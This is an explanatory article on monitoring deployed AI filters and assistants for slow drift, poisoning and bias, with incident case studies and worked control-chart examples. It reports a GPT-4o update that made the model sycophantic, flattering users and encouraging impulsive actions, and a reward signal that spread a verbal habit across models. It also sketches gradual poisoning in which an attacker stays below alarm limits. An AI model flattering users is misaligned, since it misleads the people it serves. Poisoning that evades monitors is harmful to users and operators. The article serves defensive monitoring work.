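# Detecting slow drift, gradual poisoning and hidden bias in deployed AI filters and assistants

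## What are AI intermediaries, and how do they go wrong slowly?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that selects, ranks, blocks or summarises material, or answers questions, for people who do not see everything it worked from. For example, people who use a spam filter read their inbox but seldom open the folder of blocked mail. People who see only what comes through cannot easily tell when the system has become slightly worse or biased against one group or point of view. The operator may also miss the change if it is small or slow enough.

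Other fields have faced this problem. Factories use sequential change detection, which continuously checks a stream of measurements for a lasting change, to catch machines that slip out of adjustment. Drug regulators use post-market surveillance to find harms that pre-approval trials were too small to reveal. Both methods apply to AI intermediaries, though with some difficulty.

### Four kinds of intermediary

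Content filters block spam or remove posts that break a platform's rules. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

News summarisers and answer engines read sources and produce their own text. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of respondents in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and 34% of those users ask for summaries. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source. People also use AI to get official information. *RADAR* (2026) cites a survey in which 21% of Australians reported using generative AI to find out about government services.

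Recommenders decide the order in which posts, videos and articles appear in a feed, and these feeds are now one of the main ways people get news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of people surveyed use social media and video networks for news, compared with 51% who use news organisations' own sites and apps.

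Screeners sort applications for jobs, loans or benefits. *Recruitment rewired*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. It concludes that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered to take part, so the finding doesn't show how common the practice is.

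These systems differ in how soon anyone learns whether a decision was right. A reviewer can judge a blocked message in seconds, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### Why a working system gets worse

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the correct answers, or in the system's own behaviour. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes the usual three types in terms of an input, X, and its correct answer, Y. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, as when a spam filter starts to receive more mail in Portuguese. In label shift, the proportions of the answers, P(Y), change, as when spam goes from a third of the mail to half. In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes, and so P(Y|X) changes. For example, a platform might rewrite its rules so that a post that was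 acceptable in March breaks them in April.

Medicine has well-documented cases. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. It describes a breast-screening system whose recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, tripled after a software update to the X-ray equipment altered the images, even though the AI model had not changed. Its example of concept drift is a revision of diagnostic criteria, such as a new blood-sugar threshold for diabetes.

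The distinction matters for monitoring because each kind of drift takes different data to detect. An operator can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone. But as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, concept drift can't be detected without labels, which are the correct answers for items, usually supplied by human reviewers or later outcomes. Because labels cost money and arrive late, concept drift is harder to detect, even though it is the change that most directly makes a system wrong.

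Sometimes the system changes even though the world around it has not. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title phrase for changes that materially affect users' experience but that the provider does not publicly disclose. The provider may have altered the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every user's request), a safety classifier, or the sources from which the system retrieves information. A business that rents the model over the internet may see only the same product name. Even disclosed updates can go unnoticed when the name stays the same. DeepSeek's public release notes list ten releases over nineteen months under the single name "deepseek-chat".

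Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often such changes happen. They sent a one-letter prompt to 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words. They logged 36 likely changes across six of the providers. The method is cheap and very sensitive, but it shows only that something changed, not whether the answers got better or worse.

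A system can also drift because its operator retrains it on data it helped produce. A lender, for example, has repayment data only for the applicants it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can misguide the process and remove the guarantee that it settles on a stable model.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, work out when errors of this kind grow across a whole society. Let e be the average error in what people believe and q the error in what AI systems produce. In each round,

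e(next) = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α·e + μ·q]
q(next) = γ·q + (1 − γ)·e

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, α is how strongly people amplify errors as they pass them on, δ is the share of error that checking removes, and γ is the weight of older data in retraining (unrelated to the γ used below for the false-alarm interval). In these equations, errors die away when (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. With illustrative values of α = 1.2, μ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the expression is 1.026, so errors grow. If γ = 0.9, they grow by about 0.7% per round and take about 94 rounds to double. If checking removed 15% of error, the expression would fall to 0.969 and the errors would fade. This is a theoretical model and nobody has measured its parameters, but it shows how a feedback loop can be unstable even when errors change little from one round to the next.

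In gradual poisoning, someone deliberately and slowly corrupts the data or sources from which a system learns or retrieves. An attacker might, for example, report a few legitimate messages as spam each day until the filter learns to block them. This differs from accidental drift because the attacker can guess the alarm limits and stay below them. Sources can also become skewed without an attacker. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) traces similar effects to routine product decisions and to reference sites that stop updating while chatbots continue to cite them.

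### Slow change and small change

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes the speed of a drift by its width, the number of items between its start and its completion. An abrupt drift has a width of zero. In a gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while before the new one takes over. In an incremental drift, a single pattern evolves continuously. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraudsters who adjust their techniques over months, which produces slow drift. Their yearly rush around Black Friday is a recurring pattern, and a monitor that doesn't account for the calendar will wrongly flag it as a change.

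How long gradual drift takes depends on the field. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest five to ten years for medical devices, compared with days or weeks for abrupt drift.

A sudden change can also cause slow harm. An update that raises a filter's error rate by half a percentage point overnight is abrupt by this definition, but no single day afterwards looks wrong, and the harm builds up week by week. Operators find it hard to tell such a change from a gradual one.

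### Bias that grows and bias present at launch

Hidden bias is a systematic tilt against a group, or towards a view, that overall performance figures do not show. For example, if one group sends 5% of a filter's messages and its error rate triples from 2% to 6% while everyone else's stays at 2%, the overall rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%.

Some biases develop after launch. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a sampling feedback loop in which a system's decisions shrink a group's share of the next round of training data, in extreme cases to zero. Ordinary drift can also do harm. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) cites a study of educational software that linked concept drift to algorithmic bias.

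Other biases are present from the first day. Rotalinti and colleagues imagine a model that screens speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Its developers trained it on native English speakers from one region, and when it is released nationally, it wrongly flags people with other accents and dialects as impaired.

To find either kind, an operator needs a baseline to compare later behaviour against, which can be the system's own recorded behaviour or an outside standard. A bias that grows will eventually show up as a change from the system's record, provided the operator keeps that record group by group. If the bias was present at launch, the record is biased too, so a chart that compares this month with the first month will stay flat for years, and only an outside standard can reveal the bias.

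### The example: a filter with a 2% error rate

Consider a filter that gets 2% of its decisions wrong. Each day the operator draws 200 decisions at random and human reviewers label them. Then the error rate rises to 2.5% and stays there. Assume for now that the reviewers are always right and that errors are independent.

The numbers are close to real ones. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were correct, which leaves 2.4% wrong. TikTok made about 105 million automated removals in that period, so an error rate half a percentage point higher would mean roughly 525,000 more mistaken removals.

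Published rates need careful reading before they can serve as a baseline. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) report gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 and covered 27.8 million removals. The later report covered about 112 million, so the apparent sharp decline in accuracy between the two may not be real. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) includes figures showing that YouTube's moderation of user content had an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall (the share of rule-breaking items that a filter catches) of 0.15%. When nearly all content is harmless, a filter can miss almost every rule-breaking item and still be right 99% of the time.

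In the example, reviewers find an average of 200 × 0.02 = 4 errors a day before the change and 200 × 0.025 = 5 after it. But the daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2. The shift is half that size. Reviewers find five or more errors on 37% of days before the change, and still find four or fewer on 44% of days after it.

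A hypothesis test is the standard way to check whether a result is more than luck. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the error rate is still 2%, and computes the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a significance level chosen in advance, often 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. Eight errors in a day would give a p-value of 4.9%, just low enough to reject it at the 5% level. Chauvin and colleagues use the same logic without a formula. They pool readings from two dates, reshuffle them at random many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones did.

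### Why audits and daily limits miss it

A one-off audit is a single hypothesis test, and it can easily miss a small change. If auditors check 1,000 decisions and the true error rate is 2%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, so they will often fail to distinguish 2% from 2.5%. A larger audit fixes this problem but still describes the system on only one date.

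Outsiders often cannot tell whether the rented model in service is the one that was audited. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to check. Only one named a fixed, callable version in its evaluation, and six had terms of service that restrict or could plausibly restrict benchmarking. One rater did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only what providers disclose, so it does not show that they swap models after testing. But without a way to check, outsiders cannot reliably tell when an audit's results stop applying.

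Daily limits have the opposite weakness, because the checks are frequent but each uses little data. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, which in the example means an alarm at ten errors. When nothing has changed, this rule still raises a false alarm on 0.75% of days. The average number of items between false alarms, called the false-alarm interval (γ), is therefore about 26,700, or 134 days' worth. After the error rate rises to 2.5%, the count reaches ten on only 3% of days.

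The operator could lower the limit to eight. That would catch 13% of the changed days but cause a false alarm about every three weeks. Every alarm rule trades false alarms against detection delay, which is the number of items, or the time, between a change and the alarm it causes. A fixed daily limit handles this trade-off poorly because the operator compares each count with the limit and then discards the count.

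The alternative is to keep each day's evidence and add it up. The log-likelihood ratio scores how much better one observation fits "changed" than "unchanged". In the example, an error scores ln(0.025/0.020) = +0.223, since errors are somewhat more likely after the change, and a correct decision scores ln(0.975/0.980) = −0.0051. A day with five errors and 195 correct decisions adds up to +0.118, which means that day's results are only 1.13 times as likely under the higher error rate as under the lower one. That evidence is too weak to act on, but thirty such days add up to +3.55, which makes the month's results about 35 times as likely under the higher rate.

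## How have slow failures in deployed AI systems come to light?

Slow failures in deployed AI systems have mostly come to light because users complained. In the best-documented recent cases, the operator's own tests had found little or nothing wrong. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published the most detailed accounts, so the public record is mainly about chatbots and coding assistants. Their operators faced the same difficulty in detecting failures as the operator of a filter or a news summariser, even though some of these products have little to do with how people get information.

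### Faults that looked like normal variation

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. One came on 4 March, when the company lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

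On 26 March Anthropic released code that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the code clear the reasoning at every later turn as well, so the model lost the record of why it had made earlier choices and began to repeat itself. The bug had got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

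On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that told the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. The company had tested the change for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

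A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 80% of the 500 tasks in a test. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall of three points could easily be luck. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise, but some remains if a model's answers vary from run to run.

The changes also lowered quality three times between 4 March and 20 April, each time for a different part of the traffic, and quality recovered three times in the same period. Anthropic said the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

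Something similar had happened the year before. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but the company could not at first distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints. When the reports became more frequent and persistent in late August, it investigated and found three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. One fault degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August, and another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, according to company dates quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour. Anthropic's incident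 log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company monitored its fixes for several days before declaring the incident over on 17 September.

A fault that affects few requests barely changes the average error rate, just as a bias against a small group does. If the fault affects 1% of requests and makes half of those answers wrong, the overall error rate rises by half a percentage point, the same as in the filter example. If it affects 16% of requests, the rate rises by eight points, which almost any monitor would catch. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference may explain why a fault could run for weeks before the company investigated. An operator can make such faults easier to see by keeping separate records for each server type and software version, though each record then contains fewer items.

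### A habit that grew over several releases

All of those changes had a definite start date. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clearer example of slow drift. Beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, or possibly earlier, ChatGPT's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI discovered its model's overuse of "goblin" partly by chance. Users had complained that the new model was overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked them to include the word. Its use had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time. A rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still appear in very few conversations.

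After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 a few months later, users and staff noticed a larger increase, and this time the company looked for the source. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. It averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was in OpenAI's training process, which partly uses reward signals, or scores that make some kinds of answer more likely in future. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The company applied this signal only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to answers given without that personality. Some of the model's own answers then became training examples for later models,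 which strengthened the habit. This is a small, real example of the feedback loops described in the previous section.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, so the habit of using creature words increased again in that model. OpenAI then added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding assistant. A slow drift may therefore persist for another release after an operator finds it.

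Mentions of goblins are harmless and unusually easy to count. The same process could presumably spread a slight preference for one kind of news source, and staff would then have no odd word to search for.

### A failure that tests scored as an improvement

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the checks that failed.

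The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes gave higher ratings to agreeable answers.

Before launch, results from OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems but no launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to rely on the standard tests and A/B results rather than the expert testers' impressions.

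The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI responded quickly, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The main weakness in these checks was that OpenAI used people's approval both to train the model and to judge whether the update was good. If flattery makes people approve more, measured approval will rise as the model gets worse. More data would probably not have fixed this, because a larger sample would only make the rise look more convincing. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

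### Repeated tests by outsiders

Outsiders can also ask a system the same kinds of question at different times and compare the answers. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. The law firm Foley notes in *Changes to ChatGPT's Behavior Over Time* that some responses improved and others got worse, and quotes the study's conclusion that the same service can change substantially in a fairly short time.

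Critics objected that some of the measured changes were in the format of the answers, not the models' ability. In the programming test, for example, the newer version often put formatting marks around its code. The researchers ran each reply exactly as it came, so working code could count as a failure. This is a good objection to the claim that the model had become less capable. But a change of format is still worth detecting, because a business's software that ran the replies automatically would have malfunctioned.

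NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. It records whether each response repeats the claim, debunks it, or gives no answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025.

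That is a large deterioration, but over the same year the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero. Chatbot makers had given their products access to the web and made them decline fewer questions, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains. The table adds two rounds from the summer of 2025, the first from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and the second from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes non-responses.

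| Round | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Over the year, the chatbots both repeated and debunked more false claims. The share of their answers that were false rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling. Whether users were worse off overall depends on how much more harm a false answer does than no answer.

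The average also hid large differences between products. The Decoder reports that the answer engine Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later, while Claude had a rate of 10% in the later round. But the sample for each product is small. Each chatbot gave 30 responses in June 2025, so with a true rate of 20%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about seven percentage points.

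The month-to-month figures need even more caution. If the July round had as many responses as June's 330, a simple test that treats them all as independent would give a p-value of about 1% for the fall from 28% to 20%. But the responses aren't independent, because every chatbot faces the same claims, and NewsGuard itself suggested that July may just have had fewer fast-moving news events. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) describes a round with only ten claims and a false rate of more than 28%. If every chatbot had given a false response to one of those claims, instead of none doing so, the overall rate would have been ten points higher.

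NewsGuard has also moved from monthly to less frequent rounds. The round after January's was in May, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), so a change that came just after a round could go undetected in the series for four months.

In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions about foreign propaganda to six chatbots and got a more encouraging result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. This result can't simply be added to the series as evidence of recovery, because the test used different questions, fewer chatbots and different scoring.

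The test also shows a problem with telling operators which questions their systems failed. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for those queries. A retest with the same queries might show better results even if Bing handled similar questions no better than before.

### How long discovery and repair took

Most of these failures were abrupt changes that people noticed slowly. The goblins are the main exception, and even they increased in steps as OpenAI released new models. This makes monitoring somewhat easier, because an operator knows when it released an update and can compare behaviour before and after that date instead of searching the whole record for when a change began. The comparison still has to measure the right thing, as the GPT-4o update shows.

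The delays below are a poor guide to how long failures usually last. They exclude failures that are still undiscovered, which may have been running for much longer. They also exclude some short delays, because companies seldom publish a detailed account of a small fault they fix within an hour. Most of the dates come from the two companies responsible, which both have very large numbers of users who can see the answers and complain. A rejected job applicant sees one decision and has little to compare it with, so similar failures in screening systems could easily go unreported.

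| Failure | Began | Who noticed, and when | Remedy | Time from start to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Users, soon afterwards | Reversed 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users; exact date unpublished | Fixed 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: word limit | 16 April 2026 | Engineers, while investigating users' complaints | Withdrawn 20 April | 4 days |
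| Claude Sonnet 4: infrastructure fault | 5 August 2025 | Users, in August; investigation began late that month | Fixed 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4: infrastructure fault | 26 August 2025 | Exact date unpublished | Fixed 5 September | 10 days |
| ChatGPT: goblins | November 2025 or earlier | Staff, in November, after users complained about the model's tone | Nerdy personality retired mid-March 2026; habit returned in GPT-5.5 | About 4 months, for a partial remedy |
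| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI, from user feedback and internal signals, by 27 April | Rolled back 28–29 April | About 5 days |
| Ten chatbots: more false claims repeated | Between August 2024 and August 2025 | NewsGuard, which published the yearly comparison in September 2025 | No single remedy | Unknown |

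## How do control charts add up weak evidence of change?

A control chart plots a measurement over time with a limit, and an operator looks for a cause when the plot crosses that limit. The American engineer Walter Shewhart devised the first one in the 1920s for factories that made telephone equipment. Later designs differ from his mainly in how much past data they use. Engineers say a process is "in control" when only ordinary chance variation affects it. They usually estimate the baseline average and standard deviation by recording the process while it runs properly.

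### Shewhart's chart: each point alone

On a Shewhart chart, the operator raises an alarm when a single point falls more than three standard deviations from the baseline average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of points do so by chance, so a false alarm occurs on average about once every 370 points (1/0.0027). The filter's daily limit of ten errors is a one-sided Shewhart chart.

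Operators often add rules about runs of points. One common set also raises an alarm when two of three successive points lie more than two standard deviations from the baseline, or when eight in a row fall on the same side of it. These rules take a few recent points into account, but they cause many more false alarms.

### The moving-average chart: recent points count most

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, blends each new measurement x with the previous average z:

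z(new) = λx + (1 − λ)z

With λ = 0.2, the latest point has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. A smaller λ shifts weight toward older points.

Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the limits can be narrower. After the first few points, the standard deviation of z settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single measurement, which is one third when λ = 0.2. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets the limits at 2.938 of these smaller standard deviations. That is about one standard deviation of a single measurement, compared with three on Shewhart's chart.

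### Page's CUSUM: evidence accumulates until it runs out

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Let x be the distance of the new point above the baseline, in standard deviations. The operator updates a running sum S,

S(new) = max(0, S + x − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. To watch for falls as well as rises, the operator runs a second sum in the opposite direction.

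The formula corrects two faults in a plain running total of x. The first is that random variation accumulates in the total. Its standard deviation is 10 after 100 in-control points and 20 after 400, so it will eventually cross any fixed limit by chance. Subtracting k from every point pulls the sum down unless the measurements have really risen.

The sum is reset to zero whenever it would go negative, so that a long good record can't hide a recent problem. Without the reset, subtracting k = 0.5 at each point would bring the sum to an average of −50 after 100 ordinary points. If the process then shifted up by one standard deviation, the sum would rise by an average of only 0.5 per point and would need about 100 points to get back to zero.

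The best value of k is half the shift the operator wants to detect, which follows from the log-likelihood ratio. For normal measurements and a shift of δ standard deviations, one point contributes

δ(x − δ/2)

A point exactly halfway between the old average and the new one is equally likely under both, so it should add nothing to the sum. Points above halfway favour a change, and points below it count against one. With k = δ/2, the sum falls by δ/2 per point on average before the change and rises by the same amount after it. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that this choice detects a shift of size δ fastest for a given false-alarm interval.

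### Ten days of the filter, by hand

Error counts aren't normal measurements, but the same method works. Suppose reviewers find X errors among m decisions, and the operator wants to detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁. The log-likelihood ratio for the day is

X·ln(p₁/p₀) + (m − X)·ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

For the filter, with m = 200 and rates of 2% and 2.5%, this comes to 0.2283X − 1.023. Dividing by 0.2283 gives a rule in units of errors:

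S(new) = max(0, S + X − 4.48)

The reference value of 4.48 is almost halfway between the four errors expected before the change and the five expected after it. A threshold of 10.5 gives a false alarm roughly every 130 days, about as often as the daily limit of ten does. The table applies the rule to ten invented days.

| Day | Errors | Errors − 4.48 | CUSUM | Sum without the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
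| 1 | 4 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 6 | +1.52 | 1.52 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.48 | 0.04 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 2 | −2.48 | 0 | −2.92 |
| 5 | 5 | +0.52 | 0.52 | −2.40 |
| 6 | 7 | +2.52 | 3.04 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 6 | +1.52 | 4.56 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 4 | −0.48 | 4.08 | 1.16 |
| 9 | 8 | +3.52 | 7.60 | 4.68 |
| 10 | 8 | +3.52 | **11.12** | 8.20 |

No day reaches ten errors, so the daily limit never triggers, but the CUSUM passes 10.5 on day 10. Without the reset, the sum would be only 8.20 that day, because the first four days would have left it 2.92 below zero.

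This alarm comes unusually soon because the last six days average 6.3 errors, more than a 2.5% error rate would normally produce. On average, the CUSUM would take about 17 days to detect the rise to 2.5%, while the daily limit would take 33.

The chart also gives a rough date for the change, the point after the last zero, which here is day 5. This estimate can be off by several points. In a simulated example from Bourazas, the change came at sample 11 and the alarm at sample 13, but the last zero was at sample 7, so the estimate of sample 8 was three samples too early.

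### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

The CUSUM in effect picks the most likely starting date for a change and measures the evidence for that date, while the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting date. If Λ is the likelihood ratio of the newest point, the CUSUM rule is V(new) = max(1, V)Λ and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule is R(new) = (1 + R)Λ. Earlier work on independent data found that the CUSUM is better when the change comes at the start of monitoring, and Shiryaev–Roberts when it comes much later. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, simulated correlated data and found the CUSUM slightly better throughout, but the gap is so small that an operator can reasonably use either.

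### How many points each chart needs

JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, compares a Shewhart chart with a CUSUM that uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both charts can signal a change in either direction. The table shows the average number of points until an alarm.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
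| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms than Shewhart's chart and still detects a shift of half a standard deviation four times as fast. Shewhart's chart is faster only for shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, so many operators run both. An EWMA with λ = 0.2 performs almost the same as the CUSUM. It takes about 40 points to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and 10 to detect a shift of one.

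The filter's daily error count shifts by about half a standard deviation. Its delays of 33 and 17 days are shorter than the table's 155 and 38 points mainly because its charts detect only increases and allow more frequent false alarms.

Individual waits for an alarm vary widely around these averages. On a Shewhart chart with an average of 370 points between false alarms, half of the false alarms come within 256 points and almost a quarter within 100. An alarm in the first few weeks therefore doesn't by itself show that the designer miscalculated the limit.

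Operators can also make a CUSUM more sensitive when a fault is more likely, by starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. In the textbook chapter, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.4, while the false-alarm interval falls only from 465 points to 430. It would suit an AI operator who has just released an update, since many of the failures in the previous section began with an update.

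### Four charts on clinical data

The table assumes normally distributed measurements, but reviewers of AI decisions usually record only whether each one was right or wrong. Hospitals have the same kind of data. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) compared four charts by calculating how many patients a hospital would treat before each chart signalled. The researchers set every chart to give a false alarm about once in 10,000 patients, though the intervals they achieved ranged from about 8,750 to 14,600 patients.

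The four charts were a Shewhart chart of the event rate in successive groups of patients, an EWMA with λ = 0.01, a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds, and a g-chart, which plots the number of patients between events. When the event rate rose from 1% to 2%, the Shewhart chart took 1,000 patients to signal, the EWMA 990 and the CUSUM 750. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the same three charts took 600, 350 and 320 patients, respectively. For a rise from 10% to 20%, they took 200, 170 and 70.

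The g-chart couldn't detect increases at these settings, but it detected a fall from 1% to 0.5% after 2,400 patients. The CUSUM detected the same fall after 1,500, and the other two charts couldn't detect it because their lower limits were zero. This matters for AI monitoring because an apparent fall in errors may mean that reviewers have become less careful.

Neuburger and colleagues also applied the charts to deaths after bowel-cancer surgery at one hospital, where the baseline death rate was 3% and surgeons performed about 30 operations a month. The CUSUM signalled in month 9, the EWMA in month 12 and the Shewhart chart in month 13. One hospital's record can't show which chart is generally best, but the order matches the calculations.

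A CUSUM is harder to interpret than an EWMA. An EWMA estimates the current event rate, so staff can read it directly, but a CUSUM value of 3.2 means little to most people. Neuburger and colleagues judged the CUSUM the hardest of the four charts to build and interpret.

### A CUSUM on a medical AI model

Researchers led by a team at the US Food and Drug Administration tested the CUSUM on an AI system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*). They used images from 12,800 patients without cancer and ran the model on 100 randomly chosen exams a day for 60 simulated days, then for another 60 days with a noise-reducing filter applied to the images. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

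The filter raised the model's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared, from 0.837 to 0.876. The daily figure had a standard deviation of 0.025, so the shift was about 1.6 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the CUSUM detected the shift in 3.1 days on average and gave a false alarm every 285 days. Raising h to 5 increased the detection delay to 4.1 days and the time between false alarms to 990 days.

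With k = 1 and h = 4, the delay was 7.1 days and the estimated false-alarm interval was 14,979 days. The interval is uncertain because the experiments contained only 60,000 simulated days before the change, so the estimate must rest on about four false alarms.

The change also looked like an improvement. The researchers monitored specificity because the dataset had too few cancers to track sensitivity, the share of cancers the model finds. A model can clear more healthy patients by flagging fewer people overall, which might also make it miss more cancers. A CUSUM on specificity would detect the change but wouldn't show whether patients were better off.

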